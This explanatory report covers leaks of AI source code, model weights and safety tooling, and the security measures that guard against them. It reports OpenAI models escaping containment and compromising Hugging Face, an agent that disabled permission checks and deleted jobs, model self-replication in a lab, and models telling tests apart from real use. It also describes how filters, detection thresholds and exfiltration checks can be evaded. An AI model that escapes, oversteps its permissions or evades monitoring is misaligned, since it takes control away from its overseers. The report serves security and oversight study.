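# Protecting advanced AI systems after a leak: norms and responsibility for source code, model weights and safety tooling

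## What are the internal details of an AI system, and how do they get out?

An AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a trained model and the software, data and procedures that its developer has put around it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, mostly let the public use these systems over the internet but keep the internal details secret. They do this partly for commercial reasons, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and partly for safety, since someone who holds the internals may be able to run the system without its protections. Some of this material has still leaked. A leak is any release of internal material that its owner did not authorise or intend, whether by accident, theft or an insider. The harm depends a good deal on which part leaked, because the owner can replace some parts in an afternoon but cannot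 replace others at all.

### The parts of a deployed system

The central internal details of an AI system are its model weights, the numbers it learns in training. There are billions of them, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains, and together they represent what the model has learned. Each weight sets the strength of a connection in a neural network, and training adjusts the weights until the network produces useful output. The weights are expensive to produce, but they are just a large file. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

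The weights do nothing by themselves, and ordinary software called the harness gives the model its tools, instructions and permissions. When a user asks a coding assistant to fix a bug, the harness combines the request with the developer's standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends the text to the servers that hold the weights. The model's reply may include a command, such as one to open a file. The harness checks that the user has allowed the command, runs it, and sends the result back to the model, which then produces its next reply.

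Safety tooling includes the filters and monitors that screen traffic to and from the model. It also includes material that users don't see, such as the developer's tests for dangerous abilities and its internal rules on what to block. Some protection is in the weights themselves, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary with the weights could remove such safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale. The filters run on the company's own servers, so a leaked copy of the weights would not include them.

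The developer makes the weights using training code and data, which aren't used to answer users' requests. The code and data are the closest thing to a recipe for the model, and a competitor could learn from them without running it. Credentials give people and software access to the system. They include staff passwords, tokens that servers use to prove their identity to each other, and API keys, which are strings of characters that let a customer's software use a hosted model.

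| Part | What the owner can do after a leak | What the owner cannot take back |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Cancel them and issue new ones, often within minutes | Anything the holder copied before the change |
| Harness | Rewrite the code and repair flaws that a reader could exploit | The design, and any plans visible in the code |
| Safety tooling | Retrain filters, write new tests, revise the rules | Knowledge of how the old versions worked, some of which may apply to the new ones |
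| Training code and data | Change the methods for the next model | The methods and data, including any personal information |
| Weights | Train a different model | A working copy of the old one |

Model weights are especially hard to contain once they leak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts with nominees from over 30 governments and international bodies, discusses this problem for weights that a developer has published on purpose. The same mechanics apply to a leaked file that has begun to spread. Hosting platforms can take copies down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already stored the file or uploaded it elsewhere still has it. The developer can't repair those copies either. A company that hosts its own model can roll out a fix to every user at once, but people running a downloaded copy can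 decline the update.

### The routes out

Internal details can get out through a simple publishing mistake. Anthropic released about 500,000 lines of source code for its coding assistant, Claude Code, through a packaging error, according to *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms*, a machine-written summary in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents. The released code was a harness, as defined above.

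Outsiders also break in. Bengio and colleagues cite an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems among the breaches at leading AI companies. Intruders want email partly because it may well contain passwords, plans and discussions of weak points, even though it is not model material.

An attacker can also get in through a contractor or a software supplier. Developers build on other people's code, and a contaminated component can let an intruder past defences that would have stopped a direct attack. The French developer Mistral AI linked one breach to a contaminated software development kit, a bundle of ready-made code for programmers. The hackers took 450 repositories of source code and training data, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach*.

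Insiders do not have to break in, because they already have valid credentials and know their way around, as the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) observes. Its examples include a Google employee in California whom US prosecutors charged with stealing AI trade secrets to start a company in China. Another is an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, who allegedly sabotaged the training of a model. The alleged sabotage was not a leak, but it suggests how much access even junior staff can have.

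The newest and so far most speculative route is for a model to copy itself out. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) showed in a laboratory that models could copy a set of weights and a harness onto other machines, although anyone could already download those weights. The closest real case is from July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems from start to finish on their own.

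A model can act on distant computers while its weights stay where they are, because the computation runs on the developer's chips and only commands go out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models obtaining credentials and limited private data from Hugging Face, and lists quarantining the main model's weights among the company's responses. The incident is evidence that containment can fail and that a capable model may look for ways around it, but not that a frontier model has copied its own weights out of the developer's systems.

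### What a leak is not

Four other events often share headlines with leaks. They call for different responses, so it is worth keeping them apart.

In an open-weight release, the developer deliberately publishes the weights. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of ways to share a model. At the closed end, the developer keeps the model private or lets customers use it only through the company's servers. More open options let customers adjust a hosted model or download its weights. At the open end, they can also download the training data and code, with no restrictions on use. A leak moves a model toward the open end without the developer choosing this.

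Stolen weights differ from openly released ones in preparation as well as consent. A developer that plans an open release can filter dangerous material out of the training data, test what the model does after someone has deliberately retrained it for harm, and release it to progressively larger groups. Bengio and colleagues report that such filtering can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful abilities. The developer of a closed model may have skipped these steps and relied on server-side filters instead. Its weights, if stolen, could therefore pose the same risks as open ones without any of the preparation, and closed models are on average more capable.

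In distillation, a firm copies a hosted model's abilities without taking any of its files, by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese firms of extracting Claude's capabilities this way through networks of mass accounts, and the headline on the OECD entry calls this "model theft". The phrase is misleading in one respect, because this kind of extraction leaves Claude's weights with Anthropic and gives the firms new models with different weights. Guarding the weights more closely would not have prevented it, so the developer has to find the accounts and close them.

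Attackers also use other people's hosted models without permission, which security researchers call LLMjacking. The attacker finds a server that its owner left open, or uses a stolen API key, and the owner pays for the computing. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports on a decoy that the security firm Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. The decoy drew more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the requests were probes for reachable models, attempts with stolen keys or searches for exposed configuration files. LLMjacking overlaps with leaks because it can begin with a leaked credential. But the attacker gets only the use of the model, not a copy of it, and loses that use when the owner cancels the key or closes the server.

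Whistleblowing is harder to separate from an insider leak, because both can involve the same people and documents. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues defines it as a member of an organisation disclosing the organisation's illegal or unethical activities to internal or external authorities or to the public. The company has usually not consented to either kind of disclosure, so consent cannot distinguish them. Where whistleblowing is lawful, the law protects the disclosure even if the owner objects, and the protection tends to depend on what the material reveals and who receives it. For example, one employee might give a regulator test results that contradict the company's public claims, while another sells the weights to a competitor. Both may have copied files from the same server, but the weights would rarely be evidence of wrongdoing in themselves, and a regulator could usually learn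 what it needed without a copy.

### The record on stolen weights

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented cases of model weight theft as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. According to the OECD, the Mistral hackers took source code and training data. In late 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's security. The Israeli news site ynet summarises that reporting in *חשש בארה"ב* and notes that it contains no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

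Model weights have leaked before. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers whose applications it approved. Within about two weeks, a copy was circulating on public file-sharing networks without Meta's authorisation. Meta had already sent the weights to many people outside its control, and the simplest explanation is that one of them passed the file on. The leak was therefore not a theft of weights that a developer was holding in secret, and it still seems true that nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of that kind.

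The lack of a public record of stolen frontier weights is decent evidence that none are circulating openly, but rather weak evidence against secret theft. If criminals were selling access to a stolen frontier model, somebody would probably have recognised it by now. A government that used one quietly might leave no public trace. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, and developers may be slow to notice intruders. In the July 2026 incident, the models first tried to leave their test environment around July 9, and OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on July 18 or 19, according to Covino and colleagues. Those were the company's own models on its own machines, and a foreign intelligence service would presumably take more care to avoid detection.

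Many leaks of code, data and credentials are on record. Owners can at least partly replace nearly everything known to have leaked, but the most serious worry is about the part they cannot replace. This makes it hard to reason from past leaks to future ones, and it leaves several questions open. What does each kind of material let its new holder do? Once it is out, can the developer, the platforms that host copies or a government still act? And who should decide what they owe one another and the public when a leak happens?

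## What can someone do with leaked weights, code or safety tooling?

A frontier model's weights are of little use to someone without the large amount of hardware needed to run them. The largest open-weight models are the best public guide to how much is needed, because their developers publish the requirements. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). Most people who download Kimi K3 therefore can't use it, but a government, a large company or a well-funded criminal group could buy or rent the machines.

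Developers of closed models rarely disclose their size. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guesses that Kimi K3 is about as large as Anthropic's Claude Opus could be, and near the low end of the possible sizes for Anthropic's Mythos models. If that is right, running a stolen frontier model would take hardware at least comparable to what Kimi K3 needs.

Smaller models need far less hardware. Trevor Lasn (2026), in *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, ran versions of Google's Gemma 4 on a laptop with llama.cpp, a free program that took one command to set up. Someone with a large stolen model could train small models to imitate it, much as DeepSeek published six smaller versions of its R1 model alongside the original. The imitations would be weaker, but many more people could run them.

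The thief also needs serving software, which loads the weights and turns requests into output. Free programs do this for published models, but they may not support a closed model's design. The thief would then need the developer's own serving code, or engineers who could work out the design from the weights file. A code leak can therefore make stolen weights more useful.

A stolen copy comes without the filters and monitors, which stay on the developer's servers. The developer can't ban the thief, because there is no account to close, and it can't withdraw a faulty version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI can't withdraw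 gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it is an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

A leak could also make the hosted model easier to attack. Bengio and colleagues point out that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed ones. Such flaws are harder to find on a hosted service, where the provider is watching. A stolen copy would be even more useful for this purpose because it is the same model as the hosted one. The thief could test attacks on the copy in private, then use only the ones that worked against the hosted service.

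### How durable are the built-in safeguards?

The main protection left in a stolen copy is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Research on open-weight models suggests that a determined person can soon remove it. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can only make removal harder. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that a team from the university and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight language models and could modify every one to bypass its protections. Removing safeguards once took time and deep expertise, but it became much more accessible during 2026, as WBUR reports in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

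Some open models refuse few harmful requests to begin with. The safety non-profit SaferAI gave offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Closed developers may train their models to refuse more reliably, so these results might overstate how easily a thief could misuse a stolen model. But some of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite also removed safeguards from closed models, using services that let customers retrain a hosted model, and a thief with the weights would have more freedom to alter the model than those customers have.

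Filtering dangerous material out of the training data seems to last better, and Casper and colleagues find that it works best for whole fields of science. Several teams have used it to reduce models' knowledge of biological risks. One of their filters used less than 1% of the computing power used in training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Another team tried a version of filtering on gpt-oss and found it ineffective. It's unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, since much of the knowledge needed to attack a system is also needed to defend it. Developers have to filter before training, so they can't add this protection to a model that has already leaked.

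### What happened after LLaMA leaked

The leak of Meta's LLaMA is the best historical test of what people do with leaked weights. In early March 2023, a user of the message board 4chan posted a link to a torrent of the files. A torrent lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to each other, so there is no central copy to delete. Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's public code page.

Critics feared a wave of personalised spam, phishing and disinformation. In June 2023 US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak and asked how the company had assessed the risk of fraud, malware, harassment and invasions of privacy.

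Developers built on LLaMA quickly. Within about a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published the first version of llama.cpp, which could run the smallest LLaMA on an ordinary MacBook. Stanford researchers spent less than $600 training the same model to follow instructions, and called the result Alpaca. It's hard to say how much of this work the leak made possible, because academics could also get the weights from Meta.

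There is little evidence of serious misuse of the leaked LLaMA weights. Hobbyists made chatbots that refused nothing, including some for sexual role-play, but no well-documented fraud or disinformation campaign seems to have depended on the leaked files. WormGPT, a chatbot that criminals advertised in July 2023, reportedly used GPT-J, an open model from 2021. However, investigators can rarely tell which model produced a piece of spam. Meta also released LLaMA's successor openly that July, so the leaked copy was unusual for only four or five months. LLaMA was also much weaker than current frontier models. It could write a phishing email but not plan and carry out an attack on a network. The case is mildly reassuring about leaks of modest models, but it is probably weak evidence about a leak of a strong one.

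### What source code is worth, and to whom

A competitor that reads leaked harness code can learn how the developer divides up long tasks, words its instructions and recovers from errors, and perhaps which features are coming next. This knowledge is useful but tends to go out of date, and rivals can learn part of it by using the product. They would still need their own model. Good results also don't always depend on a developer's private harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, the testing firm vals.ai runs every model through the same harness, and Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.7.

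Training code is probably worth more. It records methods that worked and perhaps some that failed, and a competitor could save a lot of computing power by skipping the failures. Even summary figures, which show results but not the methods behind them, have some commercial value. In November 2026 OpenAI published how well its successive base models predict text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

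Attackers look for flaws in leaked code, and the permission checks in a harness are an obvious place to start. A mistake there might let a malicious file or web page make a coding assistant run commands that its user never approved, which would harm the developer's customers. Criminals can also profit from a leak without reading the code. Some have offered malware disguised as copies of the leaked Claude Code source.

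AI has made reading code for flaws much cheaper. In an October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, researchers gave GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai, security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A published fix points to the flaw, which makes this easier than finding an unknown flaw in leaked code. But once the owner of leaked code fixes a flaw, attackers can similarly compare the new version with the old one and target customers who haven't updated.

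Software can still be safe when its code is public. Firefox's code has been public for decades, and outside researchers help find its flaws. A leak is worse than planned openness mainly because the developer didn't prepare the code for hostile readers, and honest researchers may hesitate to work on stolen material.

### Safety tooling and Kerckhoffs's principle

Kerckhoffs's principle is cryptographers' standard test for whether a defence depends too much on secrecy. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist working in France, argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system. The modern version is that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. The key is a secret, such as a long random number, that the owner can replace in minutes. The design is harder to replace, and too many people know it to keep it secret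 forever.

Some safety tooling, such as login systems and digital signatures, should withstand an attacker who has read its code, as long as the keys are safe. So should a sandbox, a sealed environment in which a model can run commands without reaching anything else. If reading a sandbox's code is enough to escape from it, the sandbox already had a flaw that needed fixing.

Filters hold up less well after a leak. Knowing roughly how a filter works may not help an attacker much, but a copy of it would. The attacker could test any number of wordings on the copy without the developer seeing the failures, whereas on the developer's service each blocked request is a warning that someone is trying to misuse the model. Retraining the filter helps, but a new version trained on similar data may well fail on some of the same wordings.

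Detection thresholds are also weak once they leak. Suppose a developer reviews any account that makes 20 suspicious requests in a day. Someone who knows the number can stay just below it. The developer can change the threshold quickly, as it could a leaked key. But unlike a good key, which has far more possible values than anyone could try, a threshold has only a few sensible values, because a very low one would flag too many innocent accounts for reviewers to check. An attacker who has seen the old number can therefore make a decent guess at the new one.

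Secret test questions become useless once they leak, because they only work if the model hasn't seen them. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were about four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Training on public questions, deliberately or by accident, could explain some of the difference, although the two groups of benchmarks also measure different abilities. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, has since rebuilt its main index so that developers can't train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

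Leaked safety tests are more worrying than leaked maths problems because an inflated safety score could lead a developer to release a dangerous model, whereas an inflated maths score misleads customers. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. This could get worse if leaked tests ended up in the training data of later models. Tests for dangerous knowledge may also include correct answers, which are themselves hazardous. The developer can write new questions, but good ones take experts a long time, and scores on the new test may not be comparable with earlier results.

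### How long does a thief's head start last?

A stolen model gives its holder an advantage only until others can get something equally good. Open-weight models roughly limit how long that takes, because anyone with the hardware can run them without the developer's filters. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public models on 3 December 2026. The gap was larger in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October.

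A thief might also steal a model that the developer hasn't released yet, and its lead over the public models adds to the head start. The size of that lead isn't public, so this example assumes three months. If the thief copies the model on 1 January 2027, the developer releases it around 1 April. Open models match its general abilities three months after release, around the start of July, and its hacking abilities six and a half months after release, in October. The head start at the time of the theft is the unreleased model's lead plus the open models' lag, and it shrinks by one month for each month that passes. The table uses the same lags and assumes that a thief who steals a public model does so on the day of its release.

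| Months since the theft | Public model: general abilities | Public model: hacking | Unreleased model: general abilities | Unreleased model: hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months left | 6.5 | 6 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 3 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A thief who spends a month getting the model to run loses a month of this advantage. Until 1 April, the thief has abilities that nobody else outside the developer has. After that, paying customers have them too, but with filters and monitoring, so the thief's remaining advantage is unrestricted use.

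These figures are fairly uncertain. Epoch AI finds that open models' general abilities have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, while Mowshowitz's median guess for Kimi K3 was six. If the private benchmarks are more accurate, the lag is about nine months, and the head start on an unreleased model's general abilities doubles from six months to a year. The hacking estimate could also be too low. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measured a gap of four to seven months in July 2026. But AISI warned that this didn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April.

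Mowshowitz remarks that the months are "denser now", meaning that models improve more in each one. A three-month lead may therefore be worth more than it was a year earlier, even though it runs out just as quickly.

### Do leaks matter if open models soon catch up?

A leak might seem only to bring forward what would have happened within a year anyway. Uren (2026) similarly argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models have become so good at hacking that governments and companies can no longer keep such abilities from malicious users by withholding models. If so, guarding one more model would achieve little.

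Commey's welfare model compares the benefits and harms of withholding an AI model with those of releasing it, and allows for groups finding substitutes at different speeds. Each group obtains an adequate substitute at a rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years. In the baseline, sophisticated adversaries have a rate of 0.95 and wait about 1.05 years. Ordinary defenders, such as hospitals and volunteer software maintainers, have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years. These numbers are illustrative assumptions.

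A group's rate is the sum of the rates for each route open to it, including theft. Suppose theft accounts for 0.35 of the adversaries' rate of 0.95 a year. Closing that route lengthens their average wait from 1.05 years to 1.67, an increase of about seven months. Now suppose good open models appear so often that the other routes alone have a rate of 3 a year, which means an average wait of four months. Preventing theft then adds less than two weeks. So the objection has some force, because preventing theft delays adversaries less when open models catch up faster.

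Even so, a successful theft lets the adversary skip the whole wait for a substitute. Commey argues for open release on the grounds that defenders often gain more from it than sophisticated adversaries do. At the baseline rates, adversaries have a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute after a year, against 50% for defenders, so releasing a model that is equally useful to both helps defenders more. A secret theft doesn't have this benefit, because only the adversary gets the model.

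A public leak falls somewhere in between. Defenders could download the model, but a hospital's lawyers are unlikely to let the hospital run stolen software. Opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get a strong model, would be more willing to use it. The closest of the four policies Commey compares is an open release with minimal restrictions, which does worst under the baseline assumptions. It does best in only 6.8% of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions tested.

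Open release with safeguards does best in 43.6% of the combinations, a period of early access for defenders followed by open release in 31.3%, and keeping the model under the developer's control in only 18.3%. The analysis therefore isn't an argument for secrecy in general. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, and they are not probabilities. But in the policies that do best, somebody chooses the timing and the safeguards, and a leak removes that choice.

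The timing matters most for early access. Defenders gain a head start only if they have protection in place before adversaries obtain a substitute and before the public release. At the baseline rates in Commey's calculation, a typical defender with one year of early access has about a 70% chance of doing this. With slow defenders and fast adversaries, the chance can fall to 11%. If an adversary steals the model on the first day, it is zero. The calculation leaves out leaks from the organisations that receive early access, so the real chances may be lower.

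Even a company that plans to publish its weights may think a short delay is worthwhile. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. By the estimates above, a thief with an unreleased model could have nine months to use similar abilities before an open model matched them.

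## How well are these details protected today?

The usual measure of how well model weights are protected is a five-step scale from the US research organisation RAND. To build it, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier developers and government specialists, and identified 38 ways someone might steal a model's weights, grouped into nine categories. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems.

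Four of the categories are ordinary digital break-ins: running unauthorised code, stealing or guessing credentials, breaking access controls, and bypassing them, for instance by finding a less protected copy. Another covers attacks specific to AI, such as exploiting flaws in machine-learning software. RAND includes distillation here too, although it doesn't involve taking files. The rest cover eavesdropping, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and bribing or pressuring staff. The attacks range from guessing a password to a military takeover of the building. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that RAND says gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

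The experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each route would be for each of five classes of attacker, and RAND defined one security level for each class. A defence generally belongs to the lowest level whose attacker could realistically use the route it blocks. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, summarise the levels roughly as follows.

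| Level | Attackers that the defences should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making an opportunistic or moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions, in their top-priority operations |

The institutions in the last two rows are mainly the intelligence services of major states. Eight of the 38 routes are probably open to states but not to the three weaker classes of attacker, so a company that wants to move beyond level 3 has to defend against methods it could previously ignore. In 2024 RAND thought that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the strongest attackers, and that developing the necessary measures might take about five years.

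The experts agreed much more about what weaker attackers can do than about what states can do, so the scale's upper levels are less certain. A company could also drop a level as attackers improve, even if its defences stay the same. As AI makes software flaws easier to find, for example, a criminal group may acquire abilities that only a state had in 2024.

### Where the companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Free Press Journal, 2026). Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the labs could do much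 more and "should frankly be required to".

Neither company appears to have disputed the rating. Anthropic said that defending against advanced state-backed attackers needed more investment and was a national security matter that required government and industry to work together. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

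Anthropic had already conceded much of this in its August 2026 risk report. Its ASL-3 security standard, which is part of its own scale, not RAND's, covers criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excludes sophisticated insiders and governments that chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard of protecting against those attackers, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains. This makes the newspaper's rating of Anthropic fairly believable despite the unnamed sources. There is less evidence on OpenAI.

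Anthropic's security standard now excludes more insiders from the threats it covers. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023, updated 2026) shows that the standard once left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In May 2025 the company extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. RAND's level 3 includes insider threats, so whether Anthropic reaches it depends partly on how skilled an insider the assessor assumes. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that the industry aim higher, for RAND's level 4, with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

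The August report lists ten controls on weights, including two-person approval for access, a list of programs that may run, physical security keys, and fresh logins every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts. The public version withholds caveats on six of the ten. Anthropic's earlier plans also included decoys, such as fake weight files that no honest employee would have a reason to open.

Monitoring inside Anthropic still has gaps. ai.rud.is recounts a case in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging the employee's AI use. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Colleagues found out because the jobs had disappeared, but an agent that copied a file might have left no such sign.

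OpenAI has published less about its weaknesses. Babel's summary of a 2025 *Financial Times* report describes a rule that nothing may connect to the internet without specific approval, computers cut off from other networks, and fingerprint scans for some rooms. These measures are sensible, but listing them can't show whether they would withstand a serious attack.

Anthropic expects these details to become harder to protect. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. As the company makes distillation and anonymous use more difficult, stealing the weights also becomes more attractive by comparison.

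### Limiting how fast data can leave

The large size of model weights gives defenders an advantage. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. If the data centre lets out only 100 gigabytes a day, copying takes ten days, which gives the company some time to notice. Anthropic included such limits in the protections it announced in May 2025 and wrote that they could "leverage model weight size to create a security advantage", as quoted in the database AI for Less Suffering. RAND suggests physical limits on bandwidth for the strongest protection, since an intruder can't lift those by changing a software setting.

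Ten days isn't very long, since OpenAI took about that long to notice its models' escape in July 2026. A thief can also halve the file's size by storing each parameter in four bits, usually with some loss of quality, and finish in five days. The cap also has to cover the whole site. If each of 100 servers may send 100 gigabytes a day, an intruder who controls all of them can take a hundredth of the file from each and finish in under two and a half hours.

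The company can't set the cap on outgoing data too low, because customers' answers leave by the same route. Rinberg and colleagues note that traffic in and out of a provider's data centres is often hundreds of gigabytes a day.

A cap on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building or taking a second copy stored at a site without a cap. It also does little to protect small files. At about 40 bytes a line, the 500,000 leaked lines of Claude Code come to 20 megabytes, or 0.02% of one day's allowance, and passwords are smaller still. RAND points out that an engineer could leave with a model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, memorized, and that many more employees need to know the architecture than need to read the weights.

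### Checking the model's answers for hidden data

An intruder who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers, a technique known as steganography. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), then picks one partly at random. Often several tokens would read naturally, so the intruder can encode the stolen weights in the choice between them. Filters that look for strange text may not detect this.

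Rinberg and colleagues propose a check that uses the seed, the starting number from which a server derives its random choices. A separate machine with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and work out which token an honest server would have picked. Small rounding differences in the hardware occasionally make honest servers disagree, so the checker estimates how likely each mismatch is and flags the ones that rounding can't plausibly explain. An intruder can then hide data only where an honest server might have picked a different token. Checking an answer is typically three to ten times faster than generating it, because the checker can process the finished text all at once.

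On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the check cut the share of information an intruder could smuggle out to below 0.5%, with a false-positive rate under 1%. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that, with 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, stealing a 1-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The table combines their 0.5% figure with the caps above.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy (1 TB) | Compressed copy (0.5 TB) |
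|---|---|---|
| 10-gigabit link, no cap | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 GB a day from each of 100 servers | 2.4 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 1,000 GB a day for the whole site | 1 day | 12 hours |
| 100 GB a day for the whole site | 10 days | 5 days |
| 1,000 GB a day, with output checks | 200 days | 100 days |
| 100 GB a day, with output checks | 2,000 days | 1,000 days |

Since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, a theft that takes 2,000 days would be worthless long before it finished. The bottom two rows are optimistic because they assume that the weights can leave only through the model's answers and that the intruder hasn't also taken over the checking machine. Rinberg and colleagues tested models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than the one in the example. Their check also wouldn't catch a model that reveals its own weights as part of its normal behaviour, because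 an uncompromised server would produce the same text. An intruder who doesn't mind being detected can ignore the check and send the file as fast as the cap allows, so a person or an automatic system has to be ready to cut the connection.

### Protected hardware

While a model is running, an administrator of the machine, or an intruder with an administrator's rights, could normally copy its weights from memory. Confidential computing uses processors that keep data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside a protected area. The processor sends the owner's systems a signed statement of which software it is running, and they release the key only if that software is the approved version.

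RAND listed confidential computing among its urgent recommendations but noted that it was harder to implement than the others. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked it fourth among the most important areas for work in 2026. They ranked a tamper-resistant module built specially for weights eighth. Like the devices that hold banks' cryptographic keys, the module would take requests and return answers but have no command for releasing the weights. RAND called for similar hardware in 2024, and the 2026 agenda still treats it as something for engineers to design and build.

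Existing protected processors are weaker against someone with physical access. In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems using equipment that cost under $1,000 and was attached to a server's memory. A remote attacker couldn't do this, but a bribed technician might. The protection also fails if a flaw in the approved software lets the weights out, so caps and output checks are still worth having.

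Physical security may be hard to add later. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, spent a year studying data centres and concluded that all the leading ones were vulnerable to Chinese espionage. One of the report's authors warned that dozens of sites might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary level of security, according to TIME's *Exclusive Report* (2025). The authors had also heard of an attack on a large US company's AI data centre in which intellectual property was stolen. TIME doesn't specify what was taken, so this isn't evidence that weights were stolen.

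### Suppliers, contractors and publishing tools

Most of these defences surround the weights and the machines that hold them. Three incidents in March and April 2026 took place elsewhere.

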